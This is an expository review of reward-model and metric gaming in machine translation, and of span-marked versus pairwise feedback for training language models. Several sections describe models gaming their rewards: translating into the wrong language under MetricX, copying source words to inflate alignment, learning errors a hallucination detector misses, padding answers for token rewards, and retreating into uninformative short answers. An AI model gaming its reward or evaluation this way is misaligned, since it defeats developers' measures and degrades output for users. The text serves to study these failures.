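A program pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. The word-alignment score is the F1 of the share of source words paired and the share of translation words paired. If all 10 words of a source are paired but the translation adds five extra words with no partner, 10 of its 15 words are paired. F1 is then 2 × 10 / (10 + 15) = 0.8, and the translation loses 4 points compared with one that adds nothing.

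The table shows what each check contributed. spBLEU is a version of BLEU suited to many languages, and xCOMET here gives the minimum score to any output in the wrong language. The reference translations averaged 62 tokens.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaMAX) | 7.67% | 83 tokens | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40 tokens | 1.47 | 0.01 |
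| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 tokens | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX and both checks (WALAR) | 4.44% | 65 tokens | 18.11 | 70.25 |

(An xCOMET score of 0.01 implies that almost every output was in the wrong language, so the error rates and the scores probably come from different samples.)

The language check fixed the fault it targeted, but spBLEU was still below the original model's, even though xCOMET had risen by five points. Liu and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU to added text. That can't be the full explanation, because the original model's translations were even longer. When a word-alignment check was also included, spBLEU rose well above its starting point but xCOMET barely changed, so xCOMET alone would not have shown that this check was useful.

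Each check can also create a new fault. Copying a source word into the translation gives a perfect alignment, which rewards mixing two languages. The language detector often missed such mixtures, so Liu and colleagues had to add a second program to remove foreign words before scoring. The results were also sensitive to the weight. Raising it from 20 to 25 reduced spBLEU from 19.7 to 16.7 on the tuning data.

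Human annotators compared WALAR's translations with the original model's in two language pairs. They preferred WALAR's in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani–Portuguese and 51% for English–Kannada, and judged the two equal in 34% and 39% respectively. The training as a whole therefore helped, but the annotators did not see versions trained without the checks, so the evidence for each check comes only from automatic evaluation.

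Checks of this kind work only for faults that someone has already noticed. A language detector would not have caught the wrong ferry time.

### Retraining the metric

Li and colleagues' remedy, RIVAL, updates the reward model as the translation system changes. In each round, the current system translates a new batch, and the reward model trains to distinguish those translations from stronger ones. It also trains on some older outputs so that it can still detect earlier faults. The translation system then trains against the updated reward model.

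On subtitles, GPT-4o gave the system an average rating of 3.26 after the first round, 3.68 after the second and 3.53 after the third, compared with 3.46 for ordinary fine-tuning. Retraining the reward model once clearly helped, but in the third round GPT-4o's rating fell while COMETKiwi's score kept rising. GPT-4o had also written the translations that the system was trained to match, so its ratings may partly reward similarity to its own style.

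Li and colleagues then had the reward model predict BLEU scores as well. The table gives results for English–Chinese on WMT data.

| Round | BLEU, without BLEU prediction | COMETKiwi, without | BLEU, with BLEU prediction | COMETKiwi, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 69.6 | 34.8 | 69.1 |
| 2 | 31.7 | 70.8 | 38.6 | 69.7 |
| 3 | 30.1 | 71.9 | 39.4 | 72.6 |

Without BLEU prediction, the two scores moved apart in every round even though the reward model was being updated, whereas both rose when BLEU prediction was added. The improvement did not extend to languages outside the training data. For English–German, COMETKiwi fell from 71.5 before any training to 68.7 after three rounds.

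### A final human evaluation

Human evaluation is the only check here that doesn't depend on another metric, and it overturned the automatic results in both Kovacs and colleagues' study and the WMT rankings. Its main limit is cost. In 2025, people evaluated about 18 systems per language pair, chosen partly by the automatic ranking, which remained the official result for all the others. A system with a gamed score could therefore still get into the human evaluation or keep a better system out. WMT's 2026 plan to give nearly every system some human evaluation would reduce this risk.

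Human annotators make mistakes too. A translation researcher who reviewed the English–Serbian annotations from 2025 found that annotators had left invented words unmarked and had marked correct passages as errors. But the researcher could find these faults by reading the annotations. The translation systems had not trained on these annotators' judgments, so they could not have learned which errors the annotators would miss.

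### Whether span-marking metrics are harder to game

No study described here directly tests whether a metric that marks errors is harder to game than one that only gives a score. To test this properly, researchers would need to train two versions of one metric on the same translations, one with error marks and one with scores alone. They would then optimise the same translation system against each version and have people judge the results.

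The closest evidence is discouraging. xCOMET marks errors, but MBR decoding with its largest version beat greedy decoding on only one of seven text types. MBR decoding with MetricX or COMET-22, which only give scores, beat it on three each. xCOMET also overrated the wrong-language example and the Egyptian Arabic translations. These cases used xCOMET's overall score, and only two-ninths of that score comes from its error marks. They therefore show that learning to mark errors did not prevent these failures, but not what would happen if a system had to satisfy the marks themselves.

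The marks probably won't give much protection either. A metric that ignores numbers will leave the wrong time, "7.50", unmarked, and a system trained on its marks will get full reward for it. Marks may also create new weaknesses. In the token-reward scheme described earlier, each correct token earns 8 points, so a system might increase its reward by adding harmless words.

Marks make gaming easier to notice than scores do. A score of 0.93 for the ferry sentence does not show whether the time is right. If the metric also reports no errors, a bilingual reader can check the translation against the source and see at once what the metric missed. With enough such checks, the developer could find out which kinds of error the metric misses and whether they become more common as training goes on.

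## Applying the lessons to language-model reward models

Developers mostly train reward models for general language models on pairwise preferences, but a few groups have asked people to mark parts of an answer. Their results favour marking, although the models and human evaluations were small. Open-ended answers also differ from translations in ways that change how to convert marks into a score.

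### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested finer rewards on two tasks. In one, GPT-2 continued sentences from the web that tend to lead to toxic text. The rewards were calculated from the toxicity scores of Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector. One version received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before that sentence minus its toxicity after it.

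Suppose the first sentence raises the toxicity from 0 to 0.1, the second raises it to 0.6, and the third leaves it unchanged. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and 0, which add up to −0.6. The single reward is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The two totals differ by 1 for every text, so the only meaningful difference between the methods is where in the text they assign the reward.

The researchers generated four texts per prompt and averaged the highest toxicity score from each set. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The text also stayed more fluent with sentence rewards, judging by how well another model could predict it. This is good evidence that locating the fault helps, although Perspective supplied the toxicity scores for both training and evaluation, and the researchers tuned the training settings separately for each version.

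In the other task, T5-large, a small model by current standards, answered factual questions from Wikipedia passages. Workers who had passed a qualification test marked three types of error in the answers, and Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type.

| Error type | Unit that gets a reward | Agreement between two workers |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 83% |
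| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

The workers rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, so the researchers assigned rewards to larger units of text. The agreement percentages don't correct for chance, so they overstate agreement on rare errors. The relevance and fact models give each unit +1 if they detect no error and −1 if they detect one. Even this system relied on pairwise comparison for omissions, training its completeness model on pairs of answers in which one was missing less information.

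One of the paper's examples asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model answers that it takes longer, which is false, then correctly adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. After weighting, the first sentence gets a reward of 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factual accuracy. The second gets 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for factual accuracy, and the whole answer gets 0.3 for completeness.

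### Results against preference training

For comparison, the researchers trained a second version of T5 on pairwise preferences from the same workers. Human raters compared the two versions on 200 test questions. The version trained on marks made fewer factual and relevance errors. Its answer was more complete for 19.5% of questions and less complete for 9.5%.

The overall judgments were much closer. Raters preferred the version trained on marks for 61 questions (30.5%) and the version trained on preferences for 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

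The preference baseline was also weak, since its reward model picked the answer people preferred in only 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The completeness model reached 70.9% on its own pairs, but software had built those pairs from corrected answers, so they may have been easier to tell apart. The study shows that marks can beat a poor preference model, but not how they would do against a good one.

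Giving preferences and marking errors each took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question. In that time, workers who gave preferences compared four answers, while those who marked errors studied one and also corrected it, so marking errors cost more per answer.

Wu and colleagues also removed the reward models one at a time. The middle columns show the share of text units that the reward models classified as free of each type of error.

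| Reward models in use | Relevant | Factually correct | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 102 |
| No relevance model | 0.249 | 0.771 | 179 |
| No fact model | 0.716 | 0.640 | 78 |
| No completeness model | 0.565 | 0.799 | 94 |

T5 copied long stretches of the passages into its answers when it was trained without the relevance reward model. Removing the factuality reward model instead led to short answers that contained many invented claims. The task did not specify how long an answer should be, so the choice of rewards determined the length.

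### Marks as instructions for rewriting

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), the main recent study of human span feedback, uses the marks differently. Annotators read pairs of long answers based on a document, such as a news article or a set of reviews. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

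Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote the answer, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each rewrite gives a pair for preference training, with the newer version as the winner. An answer with three disliked passages gives three pairs, and the two versions in each pair should differ in a single repair. The method needs no severity weights because it never converts the marks into scores.

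Four people compared the resulting models on 40 new prompts. The table gives the models' Elo ratings. On this scale, which comes from chess, a 169-point lead means about a 73% chance of winning.

| Training data | Pairs | Human Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Ordinary preferences between two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Repair of the first disliked passage only | 277 | 1525 |
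| Original answer against the full rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewrite | 1,303 | 1634 |

Training on every step beat training on ordinary preferences, although the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. The extra pairs contributed little, since a random subset of the steps, cut to the size of the other datasets, reached 1620.

CH-Wang and colleagues report that annotators took 455 seconds per pair to mark the answers and choose between them, compared with 419 seconds to choose alone. They evidently spent most of that time reading. If that holds elsewhere, a team that already pays people to compare long answers could collect marks too with about 9% more annotation time.

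The study had no control in which the model rewrote its answers without seeing any marks. Language models can often improve a draft unaided, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the annotators' marks. The study also tested only one fairly small model on one kind of task.

Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47), but their agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. The researchers argue that this low agreement isn't real disagreement, because nobody asked annotators to mark everything, and they might have endorsed each other's marks. That explanation is plausible but untested. The 1,448 highlights were also very long, at roughly 80 words each (about 115,000 words in total), whereas human error marks in translation often cover only a word or two.

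### Marks inside the reward model

*Text2Grad* starts from written criticism instead of highlights. Software matches each phrase of a critique to the words it refers to, and a reward model learns to produce both the critique and the rewards for those words. Reviewers can write ordinary comments, but the matching step can add mistakes.

In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model at Huawei to find hallucinations, meaning statements that the supplied documents don't support. People had marked the unsupported passages in the training data. One version of the model was rewarded only for correctly judging whether an answer contained a hallucination, while another was also rewarded for locating it.

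| Version of the reward model | F1 for spotting a faulty answer | F1 for locating the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.58 | 37.33 |
| Trained on whole-answer labels | 77.40 | 44.43 |
| Trained on labels and locations | 78.08 | 50.38 |

Location data made the model better at locating faults but hardly better at judging whole answers. The same thing happened with xCOMET.

Yu and colleagues then used the reward model to train a language model. An answer with no marked passage receives a reward of 1, plus a bonus for good writing. Any other answer receives a penalty equal to the marked share of its text and no bonus. Under this rule, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 3.29% to 1.02% on one question-answering test, and the score on a creative-writing test rose from 16.95% to 27.54%. The same reward model counted the hallucinations on the question-answering test, so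 part of the fall may reflect the language model learning to make errors that the reward model misses.

### Two fields with the same problem

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that metrics and reward models are the same kind of tool. Both take a text and return an estimate of how good people would find it. Developers use a metric to monitor a system and a reward model to train one.

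Researchers who build evaluation metrics and those who build reward models seldom cite each other. Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cited by keywords such as "metric" and "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations were to the other field, while almost 40% of those in reward-model papers were to other reward-model papers. Keywords are a crude way to sort papers, but the pattern was stable from year to year.

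To show the drawbacks of this separation, Gehrmann ran COMETKiwi, a 2022 translation metric, on a test for reward models. The task is to pick the translation that human raters scored higher from a pair with close scores. The test's developers had concluded that such pairs need more sophisticated methods, but had not tried a translation metric.

| Accuracy (%) | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
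|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| COMETKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

COMETKiwi has 550 million parameters, far fewer than the 32-billion-parameter Aya model. It was clearly the best on translation into Chinese and nearly tied for first on translation into German, but it fell far behind on translation into English. Its average over the four columns is 68, compared with 72 for GPT-4o. The result shows that the test lacked a competitive baseline that needs little compute, but it doesn't show that old metrics are better reward models.

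Gehrmann found something similar for summaries. A model trained on human judgments of whether a summary is faithful to its article did better than prompted language models, including recent reasoning models, though it had the advantage of learning from the same dataset.

The paper recommends sharing methods between the fields, such as how to handle ties and how to check whether a score difference of a given size means the same thing everywhere. It advises against merging the fields. Metric gaming in translation shows that a measure stops being a reliable check once developers train against it, so someone has to maintain separate measures for evaluation. Reward models also have to reflect an organisation's own policies, such as which requests to refuse, and no public test can determine those.

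### Translation's habits applied to chat models

In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) applied routine checks from translation research to multilingual language models. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o to choose the better of two models' answers, a common substitute for human preferences. They measured each result as a win-rate difference, the share of wins minus the share of losses.

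The number of prompts needed to detect a difference between two models varies by language. On 500 prompts in each of 23 languages, Aya Expanse 8B beat Qwen2.5 7B by an average of 0.49, with differences ranging from −0.21 in English to 0.93 in Hebrew. A few Hebrew prompts were enough for a statistically significant result, but 300 Chinese prompts were not. Many multilingual test sets have fewer than 500 prompts per language, so some published differences between models may be noise.

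The averages also hid differences between types of prompts. Aya won most categories, but Qwen won on mathematics and puzzles and tended to win on longer prompts. A reward model trained on such preferences would reflect the mix of prompts its developers chose.

Another experiment tested translated prompts, which developers often use when they lack original ones. The researchers translated 250 prompts into another language and back, then repeated a comparison between Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Aya's lead grew by 0.02 with prompts translated by Google Translate and by 0.14 with prompts translated by a larger Aya model. The researchers suggest that Aya was trained on more translated text and handled its oddities better.

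Small changes in setup also affected the results. On a German multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 8B scored highest with one wording of the instructions and Gemma 2 9B with another. When a model judged the answers, the result also depended on the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers and which model was the judge.

Kreutzer and colleagues then compared four judge models with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers. Agreement was low, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.20 and 0.28 across 18 languages. The votes are part of the problem. In 2024, 27% to 43% of votes were ties, depending on the language, and the share had grown since 2023 in the most common languages. A tie doesn't show whether two answers are equally good or just hard to tell apart.

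These experiments support borrowing translation evaluation's statistical methods, which depend little on the text's purpose. They give less support to borrowing its error schemes, and the researchers note that open-ended tasks are more ambiguous than translation.

### Span annotation in other tasks

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models at marking three things: errors in short texts written from data (weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports), translation errors, and propaganda techniques in news articles.

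On the texts written from data, the best models agreed with crowd workers about as well as the workers agreed with each other. The workers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, compared with $3.60 for OpenAI's o3-mini. On propaganda, which has 18 categories, the best model scored 0.16 on a chance-corrected measure of agreement, about half the 0.31 that expert annotators reached.

The researchers then checked a sample of marks by hand. They judged 49.5% of the models' marks and 45.3% of the human marks fully correct, though the two samples aren't quite comparable because only the models' marks included the harder propaganda task. The human workers had passed a qualification test, yet of 108 human marks, 31 were wrong and another 17 had the wrong category.

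Crowd workers did even worse in a commercial setting. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 of them to mark errors in one-line hotel descriptions written by a language model. The team ran three pilots, recruited only people with high approval rates and offered a bonus for careful work, at a total cost of nearly £800. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. Experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32.

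Workers seem to have made the excess marks because they labeled a statement as unsupported when they couldn't quickly find it in the hotel text. The problem was worse when that text was long. Translation annotators rarely face this problem because the evidence for each sentence is usually the matching source sentence, while an annotator who checks a summary has to search for the evidence.

Even when annotators correctly identify an error, they may mark too much text. *Enoki* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, reports that annotators often highlight a whole phrase when only a word or two in it is wrong. A reward model trained on such marks would learn to penalise the correct words around an error, which partly defeats the purpose of locating it.

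### Where an open answer differs from a translation

The source text determines what a translation should say and roughly how long it should be. Wu and colleagues, CH-Wang and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all gave annotators or reward models a document to check answers against, so they worked on the language-model tasks most like translation. Their results provide little evidence about advice, planning or fiction, where no document determines what belongs in the answer.

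An open answer can also fail as a whole. In the boiling-water example, the first sentence answers the question incorrectly and misleads a reader who wanted a yes or no. Yet the rewards add up to 0.9 out of a possible 1.9, because the second sentence is true and the answer counts as relevant and complete. An answer to a different question could contain no false sentences. MQM has a tag for translations too garbled to mark, and an error scheme for open answers would need a similar tag for answers that fail as a whole.

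Error annotation also doesn't measure what a response does well. Two explanations of inflation may both be free of errors, though only one has an example that makes the idea clear. MQM would give both a perfect score. That is tolerable in translation, where much of a text's merit comes from the source, but in an open-ended answer the example may be the main reason to prefer one response over the other. Kasner and colleagues say that span annotation is unsuitable for omissions or overall style, and advise combining it with other methods.

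Omissions matter most when the error marks are used as a reward. Suppose a user asks how to dispute a parking fine, and a useful answer has to cover six points. Three answers are scored with the usual MQM weights of 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, without a cap. The figures in this example are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Words | Points covered | Errors | Penalty | Penalty per 100 words |
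|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It depends on who issued the fine." | 7 | 0 of 6 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Brief | 60 | 2 of 6 | 1 minor | 1 | 1.7 |
| Full | 300 | 6 of 6 | 1 major, 2 minor | 7 | 2.3 |

Summing the penalties ranks the useless answer first and the full answer last. Dividing the sum by length, the usual way to correct MQM scores for length, doesn't change the ranking. A model trained on either score would learn to say as little as possible.

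Treating each missing point as a major error would give penalties of 30, 21 and 7, reversing the order. But someone would first have to write down the six points, whereas a translation annotator can find such points in the source text.

### Rubrics as a middle course

A rubric is a checklist of what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. In translation, the source text serves this purpose. Gehrmann notes that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions scoring against rubrics as part of that model's training.

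Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested whether rubrics prevent the retreat into short answers. Two language models drafted a list of required and optional points for each question, and a third merged the drafts. An answer that misses a required point scores:

coverage = 0.8 × required points covered / required points

Once an answer covers all the required points, it scores 0.8 plus up to 0.2 for optional ones. If there are four required points and two optional ones, an answer that covers three required points scores 0.6, and an answer that covers all four and one optional point scores 0.9.

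The researchers trained the same model, Qwen3-4B, with different rewards. In the table, "Fully supported" is the share of answers with no unsupported statements. The last column is the share of creative-writing comparisons that the trained model won against a fixed opponent.

| Reward | Fully supported | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
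| None (original model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.208 |
| Support only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.108 |
| Rubric only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.376 |
| Support and rubric | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.180 |
| Support, rubric and comparison | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.292 |

As the parking-fine example predicts, rewarding support alone made answers shorter, and they covered less of what the user needed. The effect was stronger in a second model, based on Llama 8B, where the number of factual sentences fell from 19.4 to 8.6 and coverage fell from 0.364 to 0.163. Rewarding the rubric alone had the opposite effect.

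The reward with the best balance was a weighted sum that gave 0.5 for a fully supported answer, up to 0.4 for coverage, and 0.1 for beating the original model's answer in a pairwise comparison. It was the only reward that improved on both original models in support and on the tests that differed from the training data.

The drop in support under the rubric-only reward looks worse than it probably was, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an unsupported sentence. If sentences were independent, the share of supported sentences would be about 91% for the original model, 93% for the support-only reward and 94% for the rubric-only reward. This estimate is rough because it treats all answers as average in length, but Wang and colleagues also report that support for individual claims changed much less than the other measures. An all-or-nothing test of support therefore has its own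 bias towards short answers.

Language models wrote the rubrics and judged the results, and no human raters checked whether the fuller answers were more useful. Coverage was also bound to rise when the reward included it. The improvement in creative writing is more informative because those prompts were unlike the training questions.

A rubric can only partly replace marked error spans. It can show that an answer omitted something, such as the deadline for appeals, which a marked span can't. But it doesn't locate false statements or give credit for good ideas that its author didn't think of. Each prompt also needs its own rubric before scoring starts, whereas one error scheme can serve a whole task.

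### The case for pairwise preferences

A pairwise preference compares answers as wholes. An annotator who compares the three parking-fine answers will probably choose the full one without any rule about omissions, length or merit. Tone, humour and good judgment about what to leave out can affect the choice, even if the annotator couldn't name them.

Grammar correction offers some evidence that counting departures from a minimal correction can penalise the version people prefer. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) examines systems that either repair a sentence minimally or rewrite it. When annotators reached a consensus between a minimal repair and a rewrite, they preferred the rewrite 83.3% of the time, though there were very few such pairs.

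Reward models trained on overall judgments can also be useful for writing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes one that agreed with 74% of the judgments across five writing-preference datasets. Nine experienced writers preferred the texts it selected 66% of the time, and 72% when its scores differed by more than a point.

Collecting preferences also requires no error scheme. Before the main annotation began, CH-Wang and colleagues had three people annotate 100 answers, then sorted the annotators' comments into 39 reasons for liking or disliking a passage. Wu and colleagues list the need for this kind of preparation as a limitation of their method, because each new task may need its own error types. A company that trains one model for thousands of uses can't easily write a scheme for each.

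Cost is a weaker argument against marking error spans when the text is long. By one estimate, having annotators choose between translations without marking errors saved about a third of the cost, but it saved only 8% of the time on the long answers in CH-Wang and colleagues' study. Both methods require reading the text, and reading takes up a larger share of the work as the text gets longer.

Helping annotators read the answers may improve preference labels as much as changing the feedback format would. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that splits two answers into separate claims, fades the less relevant ones and links those that match. In a study with 160 participants, the interface raised accuracy against existing preference labels by 4.7%, and by 6.4% when participants were unsure, but added 18 seconds to each judgment. According to the paper, the design suits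 factual comparisons but not judgments of tone, style or coherence, so it gives up some of the breadth that makes preferences attractive.

A team can combine feedback formats. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of whether AI agents handle personal information properly, annotators picked the better of two responses, recorded whether each one leaked something sensitive or omitted something necessary, and explained why in their own words. The omission label records missing content, which highlights can't mark, and the preference can reflect qualities that neither label covers.

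### Choices for a team collecting span feedback

Translation research is a good guide to running the annotation. Its findings about people and workloads should carry over, because they concern how carefully someone reads and how strictly they judge:

- **Choosing annotators.** Test candidates on the actual task and budget for training. The hotel study shows that approval ratings and bonuses are no substitute.
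- **Assigning work.** Give one person all the answers to a prompt, the rule that worked best in translation.
- **Layout.** Show two or three answers side by side, which yields preferences as well as marks.
- **An overall score.** Ask for one after the marks, as ESA does, to catch faults that annotators leave unmarked.
- **Second passes.** Have someone review a sample of the marks and plant a few false ones, to find out how much the first pass misses and who accepts anything on the screen.
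- **Testing the reward model.** Measure how well it locates errors separately from how well it ranks answers.

The error scheme needs a new pilot study, because the translation data don't show that a false claim in medical advice is five times as bad as a clumsy sentence, or that the ratio should be the same for a poem. The right length for a marked span is also unknown. Wu and colleagues settled on sentences and parts of sentences, while the annotators in the later study highlighted whole paragraphs.

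Converting error marks into rewards also needs care, because most of the severity mappings that Ramos and colleagues tried did harm. Open-ended answers add the problem of how to account for length, omissions and merit. A team could start with a weighted sum like the one Wang and colleagues used, then check whether answers get shorter or longer during training.

The most important question for a pilot is whether error marks are more useful than preferences for the same money. No study described here answers it properly. In a fair test, the same annotators would spend the same number of paid hours on each format. Researchers would train reward models of the same size on the results, optimise the same language model against each reward model, and have other people compare the answers without knowing which model produced them.

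Two extra versions would help explain the result. One would reduce the marks to a single score per answer, to test whether their positions matter. The other would let the language model revise its own answers without any marks, the control missing from CH-Wang and colleagues' study.

The final comparison has to be large enough to detect a real difference. In 200 comparisons, Wu and colleagues observed 30.5% wins, 24.5% losses and the rest ties. If that were the true difference, a study would need about 1,200 comparisons for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.
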